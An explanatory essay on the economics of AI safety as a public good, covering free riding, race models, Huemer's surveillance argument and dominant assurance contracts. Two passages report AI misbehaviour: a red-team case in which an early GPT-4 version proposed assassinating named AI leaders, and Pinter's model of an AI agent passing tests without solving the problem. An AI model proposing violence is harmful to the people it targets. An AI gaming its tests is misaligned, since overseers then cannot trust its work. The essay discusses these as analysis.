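# Can AI safety be provided without the state?

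## What kind of good AI safety is, and what doing without the state can mean

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or systems that pursue goals nobody wanted them to have. The gravest harm under discussion is an AI catastrophe, meaning anything from mass death to human extinction. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recounts that hundreds of AI scientists and other notable figures signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

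Private companies build the most capable AI models, and it is an open question who will make these companies careful. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for such a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this debate and ask when profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. The standard economic reason to expect that they would not is that protection from catastrophe is a public good.

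### Public goods and free riding

A public good has two properties. Its supplier cannot exclude anyone from it, and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes public goods from three other kinds. An oil reserve has neither property and is a private good. A satellite network's operator can exclude people, but one more user takes nothing from the rest, so the network is a club good. Ocean fish are a common good because anyone can catch them, but each catch leaves fewer for others. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease have both properties, so they are public goods. The absence of an AI catastrophe is also a public good, because a laboratory that prevents one protects its rivals and people who have never used a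 computer, and cannot charge any of them for it.

Free riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to pay for it. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) uses the usual model, in which each of *n* players chooses a contribution *a*. Each player receives λ times the sum of all contributions, where λ is between 1/*n* and 1, so its payoff is that amount minus *a*. For example, if three laboratories have $10 million each and λ is 0.5, every million dollars spent on common protection saves each laboratory half a million in expected losses.

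If all three laboratories spend their $10 million, each gets $15 million of protection and comes out $5 million ahead. If one keeps its money, it still gets $10 million of protection from the other two and comes out $10 million ahead, while they break even. Whatever the others do, a laboratory that spends its $10 million gets only $5 million of protection from its own spending. Each therefore keeps its money and none gains anything, although every million spent would have returned $1.5 million of protection to the group.

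The result depends on λ being below 1. A laboratory with so much at stake that each million it spent saved it 1.2 million would pay alone, and the others would benefit without paying. A public good can therefore be provided without taxes if one party gains enough from it. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties in this position, and suggest that great powers may be among them.

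The example also leaves out everyone except the laboratories. If the same spending protects the rest of humanity, three laboratories in perfect agreement would still spend too little, because they would count only their own savings. The benefit to outsiders is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. A pact among developers would make them account for the benefits to each other, but not for the benefits to everyone else.

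### The parts of AI safety

"AI safety" covers several goods, and the market can provide some of them without intervention. A system that reliably does what its buyer wants is largely a private good. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the ordinary commercial reasons for making such a system: customers pay more for safer products, and failures damage a company's reputation. These reasons weaken when customers cannot judge how safe a product is, as is usually the case with complex AI models. They weaken further when the victim is not a customer. The paper gives the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

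Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe this difference as one between direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment, where it also takes account of everyone else it affects. Developers already pay for direct alignment because it sells, so Guest and colleagues advise governments and foundations to fund work that reduces accidents and misuse.

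The same techniques often serve both ends, but it is possible to achieve one without the other. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two rounds, first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. A tester who used the version between the rounds reported that it tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it proposed assassinating specific leaders of the field, whom it named.

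Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, uses a formal model to show how far the commercial motive can restrain a misaligned AI. An AI agent inside a firm splits its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the problem. The more capacity it diverts, the less labour firms want to hire, and wages fall. Lower wages raise the profit from each remaining unit of useful AI work, which gives the agent a reason to divert less, since it cares partly about profit. But diversion also raises the chance of an economy-wide loss, and each investor takes that chance as given. In the one-sector version of the model, under Pinter's conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would leave people better off than the market does. A two-sector version can reverse this result, so we can't conclude from the externality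 alone that less AI is better.

Published safety research is a much purer public good. *Position* (2025) applies to it the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that, because others can copy ideas, private actors invest less in them than society would like. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory research has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to competitors.

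The word "published" matters because a laboratory can keep a finding to itself for a time. The computers, money and talent behind the finding are also scarce, like other resources. The laboratory may have a good reason for secrecy, too. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which better tools for interpreting a model may also help to build a more powerful one. They consider testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms separable from capability, but much research on alignment and reliability entangled with it. They also worry about their own framing, since firms that must give their results away may do less research.

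Restraint, by contrast, means not training or releasing a model before anyone knows how to make it safe. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains why it is scarce. Releasing a possibly dangerous system can be rational for one actor but very bad for society, and when being ahead brings a large advantage, each competitor's risk-taking pushes the others to take more risks. A developer that holds back bears the whole cost in lost business but shares the benefit with the rest of the world.

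The remaining part is defence against misuse, such as preventing people from obtaining stolen models to build weapons. Its benefits are just as hard to limit to those who pay.

### How contributions combine

Public goods also differ in how separate efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city's defences to illustrate three cases from a 1983 article by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. If there is one wall and its strength depends on the builders' combined effort, defence is a summation good. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, defence is a weakest-link good. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, defence is a best-shot good.

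Suppose three laboratories take care at levels 9, 9 and 2. If safety is a summation good, its level is 20; if it is a best-shot good, 9; and if it is a weakest-link good, 2. If one of the careful laboratories moves from 9 to 10, the sum rises to 21 and the best shot to 10, but the weakest link stays at 2. If the careless laboratory moves from 2 to 3 instead, the sum again rises to 21 and the weakest link to 3, but the best shot stays at 9. Whether an extra unit of effort improves safety therefore depends on the kind of good safety is and on which laboratory makes the effort.

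The incentives also differ. In Varian's model of summation and best-shot goods, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and everyone else free rides. With a weakest-link good, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest contribution, so the others contribute only as much as the least willing party. They may settle even lower, since it is also stable for everyone to contribute nothing. If all parties are identical, the best stable outcome is also the socially optimal one. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, accordingly expect the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. The danger with a weakest-link good is a single party that contributes little, and Varian finds that adding parties with differing costs makes such a system less reliable.

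AI safety research is usually classed as a best-shot good, meaning that one capable actor can provide it for everyone. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, put the technical problem of controlling a superhuman AI in this class, along with deflecting an asteroid. Blomquist and colleagues agree about breakthroughs, such as new methods for proving that a program behaves as specified, but treat the writing of common testing standards as a joint effort in which contributions accumulate. The disagreement is about how research progresses. If safety comes from many small improvements that add up, it is a summation good. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* leaves open how much progress comes from small improvements and how much from fundamental discoveries.

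Theorists disagree more sharply about restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced of two firms is ahead of safety knowledge. One firm's caution therefore does not reduce the risk while the other races, which makes restraint a weakest-link good. In Pinter's model, the risk grows with the total capacity that AI agents divert across all firms, which makes restraint a summation good. Carlsmith's comparison of deployment to carbon emissions suggests the same. Both models assume these relationships, and whether one careless developer can undo the care of the rest is a separate empirical question.

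Defence against misuse looks like a weakest-link good when the attacker can choose the target. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) models two countries that guard their weapons against a common enemy, who tries the least guarded site and may then strike either country. Similarly, a thief who wants a frontier model needs only one badly protected laboratory. But defenders can also make society harder to attack, for instance by repairing software, and in that case the efforts of many defenders add up.

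The shape also affects what a state would be needed for. AI Impacts reproduces a table by the economist Scott Barrett, which lists "mutual restraint" separately from the shapes above. By his account, best-shot goods need financing when several parties supply them together, but agreements about them are not normally hard to enforce. Mutual restraint needs no financing but is hard to enforce. Applied to AI, this suggests that research lacks money, which a donor could supply, while restraint lacks enforcement, which no donor could supply.

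Supplying more of one part of AI safety can also reduce the supply of another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models racing laboratories that must reserve a quarter of their computing power for safety. They respond by putting all the remaining 75 per cent into research, up from 50 per cent. When safety work becomes more effective in the model, the laboratories race faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Guest and colleagues describe a related "dangerous valley", in which alignment work makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but still too dangerous for everybody else.

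### Three meanings of "without the state"

In the most radical sense, *no state* means that private suppliers provide law itself. Firms and individuals would buy protection, arbitration and contract enforcement as they now buy insurance. Relations between countries already work without a state above them. AI Impacts observes that no world government exists to impose rules on countries, and that global public goods go partly or wholly unprovided for that reason.

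A *minimal state* enforces contracts and makes those who cause harm pay compensation, but it neither taxes for safety nor regulates it. How well this works depends on the type of good. Varian shows that for a summation good, a court need only make the party that could have prevented the failure at the lowest cost liable for the others' losses. For a weakest-link good, that rule does not work in general, so a court must set a standard of due care and hold liable whoever fell below it. For AI, judges would then have to decide how much safety testing is enough, which is much of what a regulator does. A minimal state is therefore hardest to distinguish from a regulating one in the parts of AI safety where a single careless laboratory matters most.

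In *state-backed private supply*, private parties do the work and the state orders or supports it. In the regulatory markets that *Both eyes open* (2023) examines, private regulators oversee AI companies under a government's authority. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers compulsory insurance through a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures, which would force developers to fund safety research jointly. *Position* proposes that the law require laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models for outsiders to study. The state can also support private supply by permitting it. Competition law restricts agreements among rivals, and AI companies have asked for an exemption so they can agree on a slower pace. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

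The main proposals ask for quite different amounts of state:

| Proposal | What it needs from a state | Sense of "without the state" |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts for safety research | Nothing specific to safety | No state |
| Restraint that rests on fear of a rival's response | Nothing specific to safety | No state |
| Assurance contracts, pledges that bind only if enough others make them too | Courts that hold signatories to their pledges | Minimal state |
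| Liability and voluntary insurance | Courts that award damages and can collect them | Minimal state |
| Self-regulation, safety rules that an industry writes and enforces on its own members | Enforceable membership contracts, and perhaps an antitrust exemption | Minimal state, or state-backed supply if it needs the exemption |
| Compulsory insurance and regulatory markets | A legal duty to buy cover or submit to a private regulator | State-backed supply |

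Fudenberg and Koh find that fear of a rival may lead two firms to hold back without a contract, because a disaster would end both firms' profits and each knows that the other could resume racing. When the risk is low, racing is the only outcome they find. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint can persist, and at high risk only their form of restraint survives. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while. It doesn't require a court, but the rivals must be able to see each other's progress and must fear the same disaster.

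How private actors behave under a state is weak evidence of how they would behave without one. Askell and colleagues include the prospect of lawsuits and burdensome regulation among a company's reasons to make its products safe. A developer that voluntarily takes care may do so partly because it expects legislation otherwise, and it would not have that motive without a state.

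## The case that only a state can provide it

The case for the state starts from how hard it is to charge for a public good. Everyone behind a flood wall shares it, so whether to build it depends on what it is worth to all of them together, whereas each person buying bread compares the price only with what a loaf is worth to them. Paul Samuelson's general condition, set out in 1954, is that society should add units of a public good until the total everyone would pay for one more unit falls to the cost of that unit.

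Suppose a wall costs $100 and three neighbours each value it at $40. Together they value it at $120, so it is worth building. But if the builder asks each neighbour what the wall is worth and charges that amount, each does better by naming a low figure and hoping the others cover the cost. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson as writing that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about such goods. He concluded that no decentralised system of prices could find the right level of such goods.

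Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people will not act for their common good unless the group is quite small, or unless coercion "or some other special device" makes them. In a large group, each member gets only a tiny share of the benefit from their own contribution. Later theorists proved a version of his claim for people who can hide how much they value a good.

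Sociologists have disputed Olson's claim about group size. Oliver (2014) points out that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, which fits the empirical findings better than Olson's rule does. A few members with enough at stake may still provide the good for everyone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that such a subgroup has a collective action problem of its own and little leverage over outsiders. If it stops providing the good to punish free riders, it loses the good too, whereas either person in a two-person exchange can refuse to deal with a cheat.

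### A billion-dollar example

Suppose that some safety work costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The world gains $100 billion in expectation. A firm worth $500 billion that would be wiped out in the catastrophe gains only a thousandth of its value, or $0.5 billion. Each dollar the firm spends returns $100 to the world but only 50 cents to the firm, so it doesn't fund the work.

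A firm worth more than $1 trillion would pay for this project. But even a firm worth $4 trillion would pay at most $4 billion for the same reduction in risk, although the world would gain from it at any price below $100 billion. Cooperation among developers helps only a little. Three firms worth $500 billion each would together gain $1.5 billion from the project, so they would share its cost if it were $1 billion but not if it were $2 billion.

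The people who would gain the rest cannot easily pay either. Split among eight billion people, the project costs 12.5 cents each and brings each an expected gain of $12.50. But a person who contributes 12.5 cents alone gets back less than a millionth of a cent in added safety, and a person who contributes nothing is just as well protected if everybody else pays. A tax solves this problem by collecting 12.5 cents from everyone at once.

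A court could in principle make the firm count the whole loss by holding it liable for the damage, but a firm worth $500 billion can't pay $100 trillion. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason not to rely on the industry to regulate itself, since the costs that AI developers impose on others may exceed what the developers could pay in compensation. It also argues that democratic governments ought to have a say in how companies develop and deploy AI, because AI may transform society. That objection would apply even to a privately funded programme that bought exactly the right amount of safety.

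### The race to build the first AI

Safety can cost a developer money and can also make it lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

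A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, since the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e* from having built it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety.

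Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose cut in safety causes the disaster, while the advantage of a higher score stays the same. Greater enmity also reduces safety. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Halving enmity lowers the risk with five teams to 20 per cent.

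Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will benefit them. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk. However, adding teams makes the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and reckless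 team then rarely wins.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do. There is a single prize, each unit of added safety reduces speed by the same amount, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The model has no state. It also has no outsiders, so it leaves out the externality in the billion-dollar example. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging teams and agreeing on common aims, and private firms could do all of these if competition law let them.

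### What later models changed

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which a developer that ignores safety may lose its own winnings, while its careful rivals keep theirs. This gives developers a selfish reason to take care, which weakens the argument for compulsion, but an AI catastrophe would harm careful developers too.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give way.

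In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, information about rivals can help sustain restraint, which reverses the 2013 result. In the 2013 model, a team that learns of a close rival can only cut its safety, because the race is over after one move. In the later model, a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead equal to the delay before its rival notices, multiplied by the difference between full speed and the safe pace. If the safe pace is half of full speed and the rival notices after six months, the firm gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed. Faster detection shrinks this lead, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could help. The later model seems the better guide to AI companies, which repeatedly release AI systems and watch each other's releases.

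*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its main scenario, each puts half of its computing power into research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule held all three to the same pace, chosen to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. If only one laboratory adopted that pace, its rivals would cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57 per cent.

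The share of computing power that laboratories put into research also rises with their number, from 11 per cent with two laboratories to 50 per cent with three and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, with four. The 75 per cent assumption comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the figure is 25 per cent instead, the common rule still lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent, but the reduction is much smaller.

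If the assumptions hold, this is good evidence that one cautious firm cannot do much alone, but weaker evidence that the laboratories need a government. The common rule raises their joint profits, so they would all gain from a binding agreement, but they lack someone to enforce it. The same paper finds that they would also slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. However, a laboratory that kept some findings private would regain its lead, so that arrangement also needs enforcement.

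### Huemer's case for surveillance

The race models concern a few companies, but Michael Huemer, a philosopher known for defending anarchism, considers a world in which anyone could do great harm. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he presents an argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer, and asks readers for a way to avoid its conclusion.

Huemer calculates that if humanity lasts another million years, at eight billion people living 80 years each, 100 trillion people have yet to live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Some of his readers replied that distant consequences count for less, or that rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of future people. Another pointed out that tyranny would also make those future lives worse. Tyranny that halved the value of every life would be worth having only if it at least doubled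 humanity's chance of survival. It would meet that condition if Huemer is right about how small the chance would otherwise be.

His next premise is that technology grows more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can turn almost any of it to harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything at little cost. His example is a cheap genetic engineering device that can produce a cute kitten or a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. Readers objected that the same device could produce cures, that smaller disasters would give warning, and that humanity might by then have spread to other planets. Huemer replied to the last point that we are much closer to world-destroying technology than to permanent settlements elsewhere. The objection about warning is stronger, since his argument holds only if the ability to destroy everything arrives before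 anyone has used a weaker version of it.

He then argues that somebody would use it. Even if only one person in a billion wanted to end the world, eight people would. Some readers proposed better moral education, or altering people genetically so that they would not want to do harm. Huemer replied that evolution and culture already discourage murder and suicide, which makes them rare but not rare enough. In the terms of the previous section, he treats survival as a weakest-link good that depends on all eight billion people.

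Finally, he rejects the milder remedies. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but they may not be able to tell in advance which these are. For the same reason, they may not know which technologies to defend against, and destroying things usually takes fewer resources than protecting them. The remaining option is to monitor everyone constantly, including government officials, so that others can step in when someone tries to destroy the world.

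One reader suggested making the makers and sellers of dangerous technology liable for how customers use it. If gun makers had to pay for every wrongful death, he argued, they would set up the best background checks ever seen. This would need only a minimal state, but no seller could pay the damages if a product ended the world. Another reader noted that private companies already collect enough data to identify dangerous people, so governments need not do the surveillance. Others replied that states have been the deadliest organisations in history. Huemer granted that governments create existential risks, but held that a technology is far safer in the hands of a few large governments than in everyone's, because most people want to live and a large group is unlikely to choose extinction.

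Nick Bostrom makes a related but more general argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, but it keeps drawing and cannot put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its present condition, in which states can neither police everyone nor reliably cooperate, and people's motives vary widely.

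Bostrom also describes dangers that can arise without a madman. Powerful actors may have an incentive to strike first, or many ordinary actors may each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. These cases call for cooperation among states, and policing individuals would not help. A race between AI developers resembles these dangers more than it resembles Huemer's lone destroyer.

Applied to AI, Huemer's argument is therefore strongest for the misuse of capable models that anyone can download. It is weaker for the training of frontier models, which only a few companies can afford. Governments know who these companies are, so they could still impose on them the targeted restrictions that Huemer considers hopeless in the long run.

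### Why governments also spend too little

These arguments show that private parties would buy too little protection. A state can compel payment and obedience, but it might not use those powers to buy enough protection either. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, addresses both problems in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

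According to Leigh, the risk of extinction depends on two stocks, dangerous capability and the capacity to defend against it. Companies profit from the first, while the second largely benefits others, including later generations. Future people have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue.

But people alive today have enough reason to pay. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who estimated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the existential risk from AI if future generations counted for nothing. His main estimate is more than 8 per cent of GDP a year, though some versions of the calculation give 1 per cent. If these figures are even roughly right, the shortfall is due more to the lack of any way to collect what people would pay for their own safety than to indifference to the future.

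But governments have weak incentives to collect it. Each can free ride on protection that other countries pay for. When a policy succeeds, voters see no event to reward it for, and a single voter has little reason to study the subject. The risk is also easy to underrate because nobody has long records from which to estimate it. Leigh notes that SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks had given ample warning before Covid-19, yet in early 2020 many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity.

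In the billion-dollar example, a country that would bear a quarter of the loss gains $25 billion from the project and should be willing to pay for it alone. One that would bear half a per cent gains only $0.5 billion, the same as the firm, and declines for the same reason. Large states are therefore much better placed than companies to pay for safety research, even without a world government. But this holds only if they act in their citizens' interests, and Samuelson doubted that voting could find the right level of a public good any better than prices could.

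Restraint is harder, because states also race each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rival economies in which each one's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of the other's. A country that pauses for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both choose less safety than would be best for the world. That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that countries care more about relative power than about disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead models two countries that weigh the advantage of winning against the risk of racing, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Whether states would hold back more than companies therefore depends partly on how much they fear the technology itself.

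The arguments in this section are strongest against having no state at all, because nobody could then collect the 12.5 cents or enforce a common pace. They also count against a minimal state wherever the damage would exceed what a developer could pay. They do not count against state-backed private supply, which keeps the power to compel payment. Olson's rule has an exception for special devices other than coercion, so the case that only a state can provide AI safety also depends on no such device working for AI.

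## The case for contracts that bind only if enough others sign

Olson's rule left room for a device that could replace coercion, and the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed one in 1998. His dominant assurance contract is an assurance contract that also pays the people who pledged if the total falls short. Tabarrok's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) presents it as an answer to David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand people could not, since each would look for an excuse to leave the cost to the rest. Hume concluded that bridges, harbours and armies need a government. Tabarrok replies that voluntary contracts can supply a large class of such goods. The editor of Cato Unbound, a libertarian journal, went further in *About this Issue* and gave the idea "a fair chance of making almost all state action obsolete".

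### Two reasons not to help

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town on a flooding plain. A dike six feet high will hold back the river, and a lower one is useless. Each resident can help to build it or stay at home, with these payoffs:

| | The others stay at home | The others help |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 950 |
| Help | −100 | 900 |

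Each resident does better by staying at home in both columns, so the town floods, although everyone would have had 900 if all had helped. If the others help, a resident who stays at home ends up 50 better off by free riding. If the others stay at home, there is nobody to free ride on, but a resident who helps wastes 100 units of effort on a dike that fails.

Tabarrok separates these motives by supposing that no resident would knowingly free ride, but that none knows this about the others. A resident who expects the others to stay home will stay home too, because even someone who hates free riding does not want to waste their effort.

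An assurance contract removes the fear of wasted effort. The mayor asks volunteers to come to the town hall and promises that work will start only if enough come to finish the dike. If too few come, a volunteer gets 0 instead of the −100 in the table. But a resident who expects the others to come still gets more by staying at home (950) than by helping (900), so the promise is enough only for people who have a conscience or fear their neighbours' disapproval.

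The mayor can also rule out free riding by announcing that work will start only if every resident agrees to help. A resident who refuses then gets 0 instead of 950, because there is no dike. If all the others have agreed, agreeing is worth 900. But a resident who expects even one other person to refuse has no reason to agree, and has a reason not to if walking to the town hall takes any effort. The contract can therefore fail just because residents expect it to. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million stable outcomes for 25 people under this contract, and they build the dike in only one of them.

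### Paying people when the campaign fails

The dominant assurance contract is meant to remove the pessimistic outcomes. An organiser offers the same contract to *N* people. If at least *K* of them sign, each signer pays *S*, and the organiser spends *C* to produce a good worth *V* to each of the *N* people. If fewer than *K* sign, the organiser produces nothing and pays each signer a refund bonus, *F*.

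Suppose the organiser requires everyone to sign (*K* = *N*) and sets *S* a little below *V*. A person who refuses gets nothing, whatever the others do. A person who signs gets *V* − *S* if all the others sign and *F* if anyone else refuses. Signing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the others do.

For example, 100 people value a good at $10 each and it costs $600 to produce. The organiser charges $9 and offers a bonus of $1:

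| | All 99 others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $10 − $9 = $1 | $1 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

All 100 people sign. The organiser collects $900, spends $600 and keeps $300, and the signers gain $1 each. Since the organiser can charge almost the full value of the good, the contract is profitable whenever the good is worth more than it costs. Tabarrok expects competition among organisers to push the price down towards cost, which here is $6 each. Because everyone signs, the organiser never has to pay the bonus. Tabarrok compares the bonus to deposit insurance, which stops bank runs because customers know they would get their money back.

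But the organiser has to keep its word. Tabarrok assumes that the contract is enforceable, so the scheme needs at least a minimal state with courts. The organiser must also be willing to stop even if only one signature is missing. With 99 signatures, it would make $291 by going ahead but lose $99 in bonuses by stopping. The temptation to go ahead would be greater for a charity that believes its safety work could prevent a catastrophe. If people expect the organiser to go ahead, each can refuse to sign and free ride.

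The organiser could instead ask for fewer signatures, say 90 out of 100. In the stable outcomes, exactly 90 people sign and the other ten free ride. Pessimism still cannot make the campaign fail, because anyone who expects it to fail will want to sign and collect the bonus. But signing is no longer the best choice whatever others do, since a person who expects 90 others to sign does better by refusing.

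### When the organiser does not know what people would pay

The example assumes the organiser knows that everyone values the good at $10. If one person values it at only $5, they will refuse to pay $9. The organiser then pays $99 in bonuses, and the group goes without a good worth $995 to them in total.

Tabarrok therefore also considers people whose values are private. Each person's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only that person knows it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the good costs nothing to produce. Each person signs if their value is above some cutoff *V\**, which the organiser can raise or lower by changing the price and the bonus. Tabarrok shows that the organiser's expected profit is

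*V\** × *K* × the chance that exactly *K* people sign.

The last term matters because a signature is decisive only when exactly *K* people sign, counting the signer. If more sign, the good is provided with or without any one of them, and if fewer sign, it is not provided. A person choosing whether to sign therefore weights the value of the good by the chance that their signature is decisive. For someone at the cutoff, the expected payment minus the expected bonus equals *V\** times that chance.

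The organiser does best by requiring about half the people to sign and setting the cutoff at one half. The campaign then succeeds about half the time. The chance that exactly half of them sign is the same as the chance that *N* tosses of a coin give exactly half heads. It is 8 per cent for 100 tosses and 0.8 per cent for 10,000, because it falls in proportion to 1/√*N*. With *N* people who each pay in proportion to 1/√*N*, total profit grows as √*N*, and works out at about √*N*/5. The total value of the good is *N*/2 on average, so the organiser collects a shrinking share of it:

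| People | Chance that exactly *K* sign | Expected profit | Total value of the good | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 0.375 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 8% | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 20 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 200 | 500,000 | 0.04% |

Tabarrok is more hopeful in his paper. He correctly proves that profit rises with *N*, but he also states that profit in this case is proportional to *N*/2, which would let an organiser collect the same share of the value from a million people as from a hundred. jessicata (2023), in *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, points out that Tabarrok's own formula gives a profit proportional to √*N*.

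The limit is much less severe if the organiser knows more about what people would pay. If everyone's value is between $1 and $2, an organiser can require all of them to sign and charge each just under $1, however many there are. Tabarrok gives another example in which the values of 100 people cluster around one half. The best contract then requires all 100 to sign, with a cutoff of 0.243, so a successful campaign raises at least ten times the 2 units in the table.

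### Why no other contract does much better

A cleverer contract might seem to offer a way out. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that for large groups none exists, under certain conditions. Rafael Rob had published a closely related result in 1989, about residents bargaining with the owner of a polluting plant. Applied to a public good, the conditions are these:

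- Each person's value is private and gives no information about anyone else's.
- Taking part is voluntary, so the agreement cannot leave anyone worse off than having no agreement.
- The payments cover the cost, with no money from outside.
- Nobody can be shut out of the good.
- The cost grows in proportion to the number of people, and the cost per person is above the lowest value that anyone might have.

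The chance that the group produces the good then falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everybody knows the good is worth more than it costs. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) extends the result to goods that a group can supply in larger or smaller amounts.

In a large group, these contracts run into the false signals that Samuelson described. One person's claim about how much they value the good hardly affects whether it is provided, so someone who values it highly loses almost nothing by claiming to value it little. To keep such people honest, the contract can charge them only slightly more than it charges those who value the good least, and that doesn't raise enough to cover the cost.

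AI safety research seems to escape the last condition, since a project costs the same whether it protects a million people or a billion. *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (Hellwig, 2003) finds that large groups provide close to the ideal amount of a good if its cost does not depend on the size of the group and the ideal amount has an upper limit. Norman explains that each person's share of a fixed cost falls as 1/*N*, which is faster than their chance of being decisive falls. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) presents contracts that can cover even a cost that grows with the group, provided it grows more slowly than about √*N*.

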